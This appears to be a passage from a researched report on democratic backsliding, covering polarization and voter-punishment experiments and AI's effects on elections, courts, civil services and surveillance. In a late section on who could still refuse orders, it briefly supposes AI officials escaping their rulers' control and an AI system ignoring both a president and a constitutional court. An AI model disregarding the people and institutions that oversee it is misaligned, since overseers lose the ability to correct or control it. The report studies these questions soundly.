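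V-Dem's scale has a related weakness, because it measures something closer to dislike than to fear for the country. V-Dem asks experts whether supporters of opposing camps avoid friendly contact at work, in associations and in the family. Hindsight may also influence these ratings, as it may V-Dem's other scores.

### Whether reducing dislike protects democracy

Experiments can test whether disliking the other party makes people tolerate attacks on democracy, because researchers can reduce that dislike and see whether tolerance for such attacks falls. The evidence so far suggests that tolerance mostly does not fall when dislike does.

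Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not*, ran experiments with about 12,000 Americans. One method had participants play a game for money with a supposed supporter of the other party, who treated them either generously or selfishly. The game changed how participants felt about the other party but had no detectable effect on their support for democratic norms. It also did not change how they judged their own representatives in Congress.

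Voelkel and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, reached a similar conclusion with more than 8,000 Americans. They tested three methods that earlier studies had found to reduce dislike: correcting false beliefs about the other party's supporters, asking people to think of a friend in the other party, and showing them friendly exchanges between rival politicians. All three made people feel warmer towards the other party, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that any of them reduced support for partisan violence or undemocratic candidates.

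These results count strongly against the idea that reducing dislike is enough to protect democracy. They are weaker evidence about pernicious polarization, because a person can feel a little warmer towards opponents and still believe those opponents would abolish elections. The effects were also short-term, and each participant returned to a country as divided as before. Somer and McCoy warn in *Affective polarization and democratic backsliding* that studies of individuals may not reveal how groups behave. Party leaders could respond to hostility by breaking rules even if that hostility did not make individual voters more tolerant of rule-breaking.

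A later experiment by Voelkel and colleagues (2024) suggests that fear matters more than dislike. They tested 25 treatments on over 30,000 Americans. Nearly all the treatments reduced dislike of the other party, but only a few reduced support for undemocratic practices. One of the more successful approaches was correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about how willing the other side was to break democratic rules. *The evolving study of political polarization*, a 2026 review, uses the term "false polarization" for exaggerated beliefs about how far apart two groups are. People may support rule-breaking partly because they expect it from their opponents, which would fit McCoy and Somer's account of camps that attack in self-defence.

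Such corrections can work only while the fear is unfounded. In a country where the government is jailing its opponents, accurate information would rightly increase fear.

### Cause, consequence or both

Leaders also create division on purpose. McCoy and Press note that leaders in Turkey and Poland divided their countries to energise supporters, then presented opponents' resistance as a reason to restrict democracy. In their data, Turkey (2002), Ecuador (2007), Hungary (2010) and India (2014) each reached a score of 3 in the year when the leader or party that later weakened checks came to power. Division may have helped these leaders win, or their campaigns and first months in office may have created much of it. Yearly scores are too coarse to separate the two. But Poland had reached that score by 2011, four years before Law and Justice took power.

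Gessler and Wunsch reverse the usual explanation in *A new regime divide?*, proposing that people's attitudes towards backsliding can produce hostility between parties. This seems plausible in Hungary, where the future of the courts and the media became one of the issues dividing the parties. When a leader attacks the courts, his opponents have good reason to be afraid, and his supporters have to defend the attack or break with their own side. McCoy and Press cite earlier work that found lower democracy scores one to five years after high polarization. We would also see that order if a leader first divided the country and then used the division to dismantle checks on his power.

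On the best reading of this evidence, polarization and erosion cause each other, and leaders' choices strongly affect both. But two processes can reinforce each other without a tipping point. If each round of hostility and erosion adds less than the one before, the decline will slow and stop. Runaway polarization requires each round to add at least as much as the last, and researchers have not measured this for any country.

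France and Italy show that politicians can sometimes reduce division quickly. France briefly reached pernicious levels of polarization during the student protests and strikes of May 1968, but tension eased within months after a wage agreement and an election. Italy came close to those levels in the 1970s, when extremists on the left and right were carrying out terrorist attacks. The major parties agreed to confront the violence together, and polarization fell. Macy and colleagues' model predicts that a shared threat will reunite the camps in a country below the critical level of polarization, as happened in Italy. But nobody knows where that level is, so a failure to reunite would have fit the model equally well.

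The United States is the rich democracy most likely to have passed a tipping point, because no other has been so polarized for so long. But social media, close national elections and leaders who benefit from hostility, which all contribute to its polarization, are still present. Its high polarization could therefore be a response to these continuing pressures, and it is not yet clear whether it would last without them.

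## Experiments on whether voters punish small violations

Elections can stop erosion only if enough voters notice it and change their votes because of it. Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether they will, because more than 85 percent of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government, and they can agree without giving anything up. Political scientists therefore use candidate-choice experiments, in which people choose between pairs of invented candidates. The researchers assign the candidates' traits at random, including whether a candidate has supported something undemocratic. The penalty for an undemocratic position is the average loss of votes it causes.

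### How party and policy shrink the penalty

*Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) reports such an experiment, conducted with 1,691 American voters in 2018. Each voter made 16 choices between candidates for a state legislature, who differed in age, race, profession, party, policies and other traits. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party. The researchers chose measures that American politicians had tried and described them in neutral language.

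Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50 to 38.3 percent, enough to lose most close elections. But the penalty was smaller when Graham and Svolik counted only the pairs of candidates that looked more like real contests.

| Pairs included | Penalty in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| A Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
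| The same, with different policies | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| The same, with the Republican to the right on both policies | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

When a candidate loses 3.5 points to a rival, the margin between them shrinks by 7. In 2016 only about 5 percent of US House districts had a margin that small, so most candidates from the stronger party could have broken a democratic rule and still won. However, the interval for the last estimate runs from no penalty to almost 10 points. The experiment clearly shows that the penalty shrinks in realistic contests, but it doesn't establish that the penalty almost disappears.

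Voters were also more lenient towards their own party. When their party's candidate took an undemocratic position, about 13 percent of those who would otherwise have supported the candidate switched. When the other party's candidate took such a position, 34 percent of those who would have crossed party lines to support that candidate switched back. Democrats and Republicans applied this double standard about equally.

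A simplified version of Graham and Svolik's model shows how voters can care about democracy and still rarely act on it. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a policy scale from 0 to 100. Their dissatisfaction with a candidate is the square of the distance between the candidate's position and their own, and an undemocratic act adds 400, as much as a policy 20 points away from their ideal. If the candidates stand at 30 and 70, the one at 70 normally wins everyone above 50, but loses the voters between 50 and 55 after an undemocratic act. If the candidates instead stand at 10 and 90, the one at 90 loses only the voters between 50 and 52.5 for the same act. Voters care about democracy equally in both cases, but half as many change their vote in the second because the alternative is further from what they want.

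This may help explain why making Americans like the other party more did little to strengthen their support for democratic norms. A voter who likes the other party more would still give up a preferred tax or immigration policy by voting for it.

Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The day before Montana's special election for the US House in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from *The Guardian*. Officials had already received more than 92 percent of the absentee ballots, so few absentee voters could react, but people who voted the next day could. In 87 precincts, the researchers compared how the two groups' votes had shifted since November 2016.

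Gianforte lost about 3.6 points among election-day voters because of the assault, but he still won the election by six points. The estimates imply a loss of about 8 points in an evenly divided precinct and almost none where Republicans had won three-quarters of the vote in 2016. This is evidence that party loyalty limits punishment outside experiments too. It is weaker evidence about gradual erosion, because an assault is sudden, easy to understand, and offensive even to people who don't care about press freedom.

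### Whether voters agree on what is undemocratic

Most of Graham and Svolik's participants had correctly identified the undemocratic positions in an earlier survey, so they seemed to know what they were giving up. Krishnarajan (2022) argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* that many people avoid choosing between democracy and their own side by persuading themselves that their side has done nothing undemocratic.

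About 3,300 Americans in one experiment read short descriptions of an unnamed senator's behaviour and were asked how it affected democracy. In one scenario, the senator hosted a dinner for a group that wanted either more or less immigration. In the undemocratic version of that scenario, the senator also traded political influence for the group's money. In other scenarios, the senator proposed restricting opponents' right to protest, campaign or run for office.

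When an undemocratic act served a right-wing policy, 62 percent of left-wing participants considered it highly undemocratic. Only 36 percent did when a similar act served a left-wing policy. Among right-wing participants, 51 percent considered the act highly undemocratic when it served a left-wing policy, and 27 percent did when it served a right-wing one. Nearly half of each side also thought that ordinary, lawful behaviour by the other side made the country much less democratic.

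In their written explanations, people either ignored the violation and judged the policy, or argued that whatever was good for the country was good for democracy. Krishnarajan had asked about approval of the senator first, to reduce the risk that people would use their other answers to express it. Because some might also have had a different idea of democracy, he asked each person before the experiment which feature of democracy mattered most. The bias remained when he asked how the senator's behaviour affected that feature.

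The bias was larger for the most extreme proposals than for the small violations. This is some evidence against Fearon's argument that open attacks help citizens coordinate, since people may easily see an open attack and still disagree about whether it is an attack on democracy. But participants judged one senator's proposal, and they might have agreed more readily if a president had cancelled an election.

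Krishnarajan repeated the main part of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies and found the same bias. The bias was weaker in old, well-functioning democracies and stronger in those that had recently backslid. People's readiness to excuse their own side may have made backsliding easier in those countries, or leaders may have taught their supporters the excuses.

Other experiments suggest that people protect the parts of democracy they value. *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* reports that Polish voters with a stronger commitment to liberal democracy were more likely to punish violations, even by their own party. *Democracy I Like* reports that people in Germany and Poland defended the institutions they personally considered important. A leader may therefore lose little support by weakening a court or an audit office that few voters value, even if voters would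 defend an election.

*Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* argues that voters can also set aside their commitment to democracy when they fear that the other side will break the rules first.

### Whether small steps draw less punishment

Most of these experiments show each violation once, so they cannot test whether voters tolerate more from a leader who moves slowly. Haggard and Kaufman illustrate how small steps confuse people by asking, in *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, whether Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was already an autocrat in 2007, in 2011 or only when he became president in 2014. But the example does not show that Turks would have resisted the same changes if he had made them all at once.

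Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, describes his experiment as the first to test how the order of violations affects voters. In January 2024 he asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a governor who shared their policy views and, unless they were independents, their party. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor before the end of the term (a recall).

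Three groups saw the same six violations in different orders. The mildest was barring election officials from accepting non-partisan donations to help run elections, and the most serious was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission. A fourth group saw six controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill.

| Order of the governor's actions | Voted for recall after the first action | Had voted for recall by the second | Never voted for recall |
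|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest violation first | 30% | 46% | 18–19% |
| Most serious violation first | 52% | 68% | 18–19% |
| No violations | not stated | not stated | 40% |

Starting with small violations therefore delayed votes to remove the governor but made almost no difference to how many people eventually voted for removal. A mixed order worked about as well for the governor as a steady increase in severity. A real leader may use the extra time to take over the body that runs the next election, but in the experiment the governor's earlier actions never made a recall harder.

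Yeung's results also give little support to Grillo and Prato's idea that a leader can gain by starting badly and then showing restraint, since about half of the participants voted to remove the governor before seeing any restraint. But the governor in Yeung's experiment kept committing violations instead of backing down like the leader in Grillo and Prato's model.

Voters might be adding up the damage. In an earlier survey, people rated the mildest violation at about 50 out of 100 for harm to democracy and the most serious at 68. Suppose the six violations score 50, 54, 57, 61, 64 and 68, and a voter wants the governor removed once the total reaches 180. She votes for removal after the fourth violation if the mildest comes first, and after the third if the most serious comes first. She remembers every violation in both cases, and starting with the mildest delays her vote for removal by only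 three months.

Yeung did not include a condition in which the same total harm happened all at once. To add one in Corvia, researchers could tell one group that the president had filled five posts with loyalists in each of ten rounds, and another that he had filled none in the first nine rounds and 50 in the tenth. Both groups would then vote with loyalists in the same 50 posts. If the first group punished the president less, gradual change would have weakened its response.

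Graham and Svolik's results include some evidence for the opposite conclusion. Candidates lost 10.6 points if they backed a redistricting plan that would give their party two extra seats despite its falling support. The penalty for a ten-seat version was smaller than the 14.1-point penalty for ignoring court rulings, so five times as many seats raised the penalty by at most about a third. A politician punished separately for each plan would therefore lose less support by taking all ten seats at once than by taking two at a time. But each candidate backed only one plan, so the experiment does not show whether voters would punish five small plans five times or only once.

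Small steps may also escape punishment because people do not see where they lead. *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, a working paper by Clayton (2022), compared Americans' reactions to "groundwork" changes in election rules and to the power grabs those changes make possible. People found the groundwork much less threatening and were more willing to support it. When their own party was responsible, comfortable majorities of partisans approved of the groundwork.

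This supports the premise that erosion can go unnoticed, but the lower ratings may be partly reasonable, because a law that lets a legislature review election results does no harm unless legislators abuse it. Clayton's comparison shows that people react less to preparations for seizing power than to the seizure itself. It doesn't show that they react less to the same amount of harm when it is divided into smaller steps.

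Evidence on how people get used to slow change has to come from outside politics. Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, studied more than two billion social media posts in the United States. People judged the weather against the past few years, so unusual temperatures drew fewer comments once they had become common. But the posts suggested that these temperatures still worsened people's moods as much as before. If politics works similarly, voters could stop talking about a captured court while still disliking its effects. The comparison is loose, because politicians and journalists have more reason to remind voters of political changes than of changes in the weather.

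### What real voters face

Candidate-choice experiments probably overstate how often voters notice violations, since every participant reads about them. In real life, a change to an election commission competes for attention with other news. Supporters may also feel attached to a leader they have followed for years, and the leader can offer a justification.

The experiments do not include an organised opposition that could explain the combined effect of a series of small changes. Participants also choose alone, so the experiments cannot show whether people would act once they saw others acting, as people do in the coordination models.

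Whether voters punish violations also depends on the alternative they are given. Voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment could punish a candidate only by choosing a rival, often from the other party. Those in Yeung's could remove a governor without choosing a replacement, and 60 percent voted to do so at least once even when the governor had committed no violations. His figures therefore overstate how easily voters would remove a governor, although the 21-point difference between governors with and without violations is good evidence that people objected to the violations.

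Hungary's 2026 election suggests that voters can stop democratic erosion even when they vote mainly for other reasons. More Hungarians appear to have voted over prices, stagnation and corruption than over the condition of the courts. Péter Magyar's past in Fidesz may also have made him acceptable to people who would never have voted for the old opposition. That would fit Graham and Svolik's finding that voters switch more readily when the alternative is close to their own views.

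These motives are hard to separate, because weak checks make corruption easier. A voter angry about stolen public money may be punishing the capture of prosecutors and auditors without realizing it. But this punishment comes after people have felt the damage, and a leader who weakens the same institutions during an economic boom may escape it.

It also gives the winners less reason to limit their own power. Voters who removed Viktor Orbán over prices may not object if Tisza keeps an electoral system that lets it amend the constitution alone, as long as living standards improve.

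## What AI has done to democratic checks so far

Voters can punish a leader for weakening democracy only if they learn what the leader has done, and AI now affects some of what they see and read. Governments use AI to decide who owes them money and to identify protesters. Researchers have measured AI's effects on opinion much more thoroughly than its effects on courts, civil servants or soldiers, so the lack of measured harm to those institutions is only weak evidence that they are safe.

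### Persuasion in experiments

AI can now change people's opinions in a written conversation more effectively than skilled humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI system. The most persuasive humans could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance.

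| Human persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (a later experiment) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

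When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

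Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports experiments during recent American, Canadian and Polish elections in which an AI system argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Scientific American, it moved Americans' preferences by a couple of points out of 100, more than a typical campaign ad does, and moved Canadians' and Poles' preferences further. Nature Asia cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

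*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before a conversation with AI reduced the AI's influence by about 46 percent.

Persuading voters is a normal part of democracy, so these experiments do not show erosion. An opposition party that the public broadcaster ignores could use the same technology to reach voters. AI would weaken elections as a check if only the government could use it, or if false claims hid what the government was doing.

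### From a conversation to an election result

A large effect in an experiment can become a very small one in an election. Suppose Corvia, the invented country from earlier sections, has a million voters, and the governing party gets 5 percent of them to have a long conversation with its AI system. If 4 percent of those people switch to the party from its rival, it gains 2,000 votes and the rival loses 2,000, which changes the margin by 0.4 percentage points. If half of them switch back before polling day, the change is 0.2 points. That could still decide a contest as close as the 2000 presidential election in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. But the rival could also run its own AI campaign.

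Even 5 percent may be hard to reach. The policy conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for a study. Few voters would give a campaign that much attention, and those who did might already support it.

Chatbots that people consult by choice could have a wider reach. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot. But in tests for States United's *AI and Elections*, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9 percent of queries about governor's races, mostly because of Arizona's large and changing field.

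A chatbot with reliable sources can help voters, though. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 Californians and Texans during the 2024 election cycle. People who used an AI guide based on nonpartisan data became less hostile to the other party and chose candidates closer to their own views. They also reported a stronger intention to vote, which doesn't show that more of them voted.

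### Hungary's AI-made campaign

Fidesz's 2026 campaign is a rare test of AI use by a government that had already weakened many checks. Early that year the party posted a realistic AI-generated video in which a girl waits for her father to come home from war and soldiers execute him. *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, a study by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, reports that the video had 714,000 views on the page of Fidesz's Budapest branch and 842,000 on the party's central page. Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" that included a tax on pets, according to *Hungary's 2026 Election* by Krekó, Demény and colleagues.

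Political Capital surveyed 1,000 Hungarians by telephone in late March. Of those who used social media, 73 percent said they had seen manipulative AI-generated political content. Among people who had seen such videos, 52 percent had been unsure whether one was real, and 37 percent said a fake had fooled them. The true figure may be higher, because people who still believe a fake can't report that it fooled them. Nine in ten respondents called the political use of such material completely unacceptable.

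The videos reached many people, but the government's main message did not spread. Political Capital cites polls in which the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. Most government supporters believed that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, while 62 percent of the wider population rejected the claim.

Other changes could also explain this failure. Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the European Union in autumn 2025. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz and its allies had paid €9.2 million for 87 percent of the political advertising on the two companies' platforms in Hungary. AI-generated videos sometimes got past the companies' filters but did not make up for the lost advertising. Péter Magyar also warned voters about smear campaigns before they began. Interviewed in *Why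 were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár, 2026), the media researcher Ágnes Urbán argues that Fidesz used AI too early and too cheaply. She also thinks propaganda mobilised many of the people who did not believe it.

Fidesz was unpopular and lost the election despite using AI videos and controlling public television. It is less clear that the videos had no effect or backfired, because nobody has compared similar voters who did and did not see them, and Fidesz might have lost by more without them. The Sun's *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections* reports that Magyar also used some AI, including an unlabelled fake photograph of himself in combat uniform.

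### The American midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The estimate is probably too low. The researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), so they would miss a convincing ad that nobody had labelled.

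More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) doubted that the ads had made much difference. But Republicans did badly across the country, so their defeats don't show whether the ads helped, hurt or had no effect. In Texas, Ken Paxton won the Republican Senate primary after an ad supporting him showed his opponent dancing with a Democrat. He then lost to the Democrat James Talarico, whom his side had also attacked with AI-generated fakes.

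*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) measures AI-generated text and images on the websites, social media accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Incumbents produced less of it than challengers, so in the United States it was not mainly a tool of people already in office. State laws on deceptive AI content seemed to make little difference. Candidates in states with them used modestly less AI in federal contests, but not in state or local ones.

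The evidence on elections shows that AI use has increased rapidly, with no measured effect on who won. AI may still have damaged trust. NHPR cites a survey in which 61 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. A losing candidate could exploit that concern even if the deepfakes had changed few votes.

### Petitions, public comments and legislatures

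Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI makes it easier to imitate public demand, because it can draft ballot initiatives, organise the collection of signatures and tailor arguments to individual voters. His main example is a forecast, an imagined European referendum in 2029 in which AI-generated campaigners help pass a law for mass deportations. He also links AI to real votes, including Slovakia's in 2023, when a fake recording of a candidate circulated days before polling, but he says only that the recording may have affected the result.

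Legislators seem to have trouble recognising AI-written emails. In a field experiment in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent thousands of American state legislators emails written either by people or by GPT-3, an early language model that writes much worse than newer ones. The legislators answered the AI-written emails almost as often, with a response rate about two percentage points lower.

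A case in Southern California shows how this could affect a decision. In 2025 the regional air-quality board received more than 20,000 comments through an AI-assisted platform, most of them opposing proposed limits on pollution from gas heaters. The board narrowly rejected the limits. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that some of the supposed senders said they had not written to the board. But the board also faced ordinary lobbying, so the comments may not have decided the vote. Fake comments also predate generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments a federal regulator received about internet rules in 2017 were fake.

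These cases suggest that officials have become somewhat less able to learn reliably what the public wants. They don't show that AI has made any legislature less able to restrain an executive. The US Congress became much weaker in 2025, but the Republican majority's loyalty to the president is enough to explain this.

AI can also help people deliberate. In Google DeepMind experiments that Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, an AI system read the opinions of small groups in Britain and drafted statements that their members might all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided, but they had no power to make decisions. The Carnegie Endowment describes many similar projects and considers them promising, though it acknowledges that AI seems so far to have done little to renew democracy.

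### The press and public information

AI has made it easier to plant false stories in real news outlets. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. A researcher who studies such operations said that legitimate outlets had published some of the stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Nobody has shown that the stories changed readers' opinions.

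Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, also tested whether popular chatbots protect people from false information. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise images, audio or video as AI-generated, even when they had produced the material themselves.

AI may do more harm to the press by taking away its readers. The Pew Research Center tracked Americans' web browsing in March 2025 and found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of those without one. These figures cover all websites, not just news sites, and searches that produce summaries may differ from those that don't. But many news organisations depend on visits from search for income, and one that cannot pay reporters will expose less.

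Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn in *Science* that coordinated "swarms" of AI accounts could maintain identities over time, adapt to each community and create a false impression of public agreement. Such swarms would be especially harmful in the coordination models, where citizens decide whether to resist by judging what others think. This is a forecast, and no study has measured how such a swarm affects a real election or protest.

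### Courts and civil servants

Most of the documented harm AI has done to courts has come from errors. In October 2025 two American federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft rulings containing serious mistakes, which both judges had since withdrawn. Such mistakes waste time and damage trust, but they do not make a court less willing to rule against a government. In a field experiment in Wisconsin, some judges received an algorithm's assessment of the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime. Imai and colleagues found that the assessment had little effect on the judges' decisions, so the judges had not simply deferred to it.

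There is better evidence of erosion in the civil service, though the clearest case involved simple automation rather than AI. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread welfare recipients' income evenly over the year and demanded money back if the result did not match what they had reported. This produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. Officials had previously examined about 20,000 cases a year by hand, but the automated system could send that many notices in a week. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Automation had removed the officials who might have questioned each demand, and the courts stopped the scheme only after it had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

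The loss of experienced officials in 2025 probably weakened the US civil service as a check, but AI was a small part of the cause. About 317,000 federal employees left that year, and the government hired only about 68,000. Most of the departures followed resignation offers, retirements and dismissals, and AI had not taken over most of the work. But the administration used AI to help decide what to cut. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a tool for finding unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs read only the first part of each document and valued some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million, though staff could still overrule it.

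Automation can also improve public services. Togo used machine learning and mobile-phone data to choose recipients of emergency cash during the pandemic. Aiken and colleagues (2022) estimated that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than choosing recipients by region or district would have. The British government credits AI with helping it recover a record £480 million lost to fraud in the year to April 2025, although it is unclear from this figure how much investigators would have recovered without AI.

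### Police, soldiers and surveillance

The strongest evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local governments' facial-recognition purchases with news-based data on unrest. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that the systems caused it.

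The researchers used the weather to get around this problem, since people protest more when it is good. Suppose good weather normally brings ten extra protests to a city, but only six to a similar city with many facial-recognition cameras. The difference suggests that the cameras prevented four. Beraja and colleagues found that the weather did have less effect on unrest where local police had bought more of the technology. The study shows that surveillance can strengthen an autocracy, but it doesn't show that surveillance can end a democracy, because China had no competitive elections or independent courts to lose.

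In Hungary, by contrast, a threat of surveillance failed. In March 2025 parliament banned the annual Pride march and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. That June the march in Budapest drew a record crowd, which organisers put at well over 100,000, and the police later said they would not penalise participants. The threat may have failed because so many people came that punishing them all was impractical, so it might still work against a small protest.

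There is little sign so far that AI has replaced soldiers or police who might refuse an order. South Korea's martial law in 2024 still depended on officers and troops, several of whom delayed or disobeyed. This is only one case, and the replacement that Davidson and colleagues fear would be hard to observe before a coup attempt.

### Separating AI from decline already under way

No cross-national study appears to have separated AI's effect on democracy from backsliding that had already begun. Another paper by Beraja and colleagues, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), comes closest. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and that these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. The technology may have contributed to the decline, or governments may have bought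 it because they were already becoming more repressive.

Suppose a country's democracy score falls by 0.02 a year for five years before its government buys a surveillance system, and at the same rate for five years after. The score is then 0.10 lower than on the day of the purchase, but it might have fallen just as far without the system. Researchers would need to compare the country with others that had been declining at the same rate and did not buy such a system.

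Such a comparison is even harder for generative AI, because chatbots reached most countries within a few years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, leaving few countries without them to compare against. V-Dem's scores so far cover only three full years since the release, and the world average had already been falling for a decade before it. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that a focus on AI distracts from more direct threats to elections, such as taking away people's ability to vote. The evidence so far supports ranking those threats above AI for elections, but there is much less evidence about officials and security forces, because few researchers have measured AI's effect on them.

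## How far the record of backsliding carries over to AI

Little direct evidence exists about AI's effect on officials and security forces, so anyone judging the risk has to reason from earlier democratic declines. Those declines are a good guide only if erosion caused by AI would resemble them. It might differ by having no leader behind it, leaving fewer people able to reverse it, affecting many countries at once, or moving faster than the election cycle.

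### Decline without a leader

In executive aggrandizement, people can blame a particular leader. Hungarians could vote against Viktor Orbán, and Brazilian judges could ban Jair Bolsonaro from office. If AI weakens checks through many separate decisions to automate, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no such leader to remove. A new government would face the same pressure to automate and might well keep the software its predecessor bought.

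Some past declines also happened without a single leader. Germany's parliament lost most of its role in lawmaking before Hitler took office, largely because its parties could not form a majority. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued unlawful welfare debts for about four years. These two cases suggest that leaderless erosion can do serious damage before anyone stops it, but they are too few to show how often that happens.

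In one respect, erosion without a leader should be easier to repair. Poland's new government has struggled with judges who have long terms and a president who can veto its laws. Software has no term of office, so a minister can order officials to check debts by hand again. But those officials may no longer be there. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. An agency that has trained no auditors for ten years cannot quickly hire experienced ones, so the damage could persist even after the agency stops relying on the software.

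### Who could still refuse

Attempts to seize or keep power have often failed because people refused to help. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, a general strike and uncooperative civil servants defeated them within days. Officers slowed the operation against South Korea's parliament in 2024, and the commanders of Brazil's army and air force rejected Bolsonaro's decree.

AI could replace some of these people much more easily than others. The judges who rejected Donald Trump's lawsuits, and the Georgia official who would not "find" him votes, held powers that the law gives to their offices. A government that wanted software to decide such cases would have to change the law openly, which would alert its opponents. Soldiers, police and clerks mostly carry out other people's decisions, and a government can often automate their work through ordinary purchases.

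Automation would have threatened the outcome more in South Korea than in the United States. American officials used their legal authority to block most of Trump's plan, whereas South Korea's parliament could vote in time partly because troops arrived late. But legal authority depends on people further down obeying it, so a court order would do little to stop a security force whose machines took instructions only from the president.

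*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the opposite prediction, that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that these states rely on threats of punishment and on appeals to loyalty and sacrifice, neither of which works on a machine. Automation would also leave them with many redundant and disaffected citizens.

The disagreement is partly about whether rulers will be able to control their AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI officials would not challenge authority, but only if someone successfully controls them. Even if rulers fail to control them, democracy may not benefit. The South Korean officers who hesitated had reasons their fellow citizens could understand, such as doubts about whether an order was lawful, whereas an AI system that ignored a president might ignore the constitutional court too.

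### Oil wealth and democracy

Every government so far has needed its people's work, but states funded mainly by oil have needed little tax revenue from them. These states are the nearest historical test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that reliance on oil exports was associated with less democracy, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He considered three explanations. A government with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, so people demand less say in how it rules. It can also pay for stronger security forces. Finally, oil-based growth may not bring the social and cultural changes that usually help produce democracy.

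The argument about AI relies on similar reasoning, but the part about taxes is disputed even for oil states. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation had led people in the Middle East to demand accountability. Harsh taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

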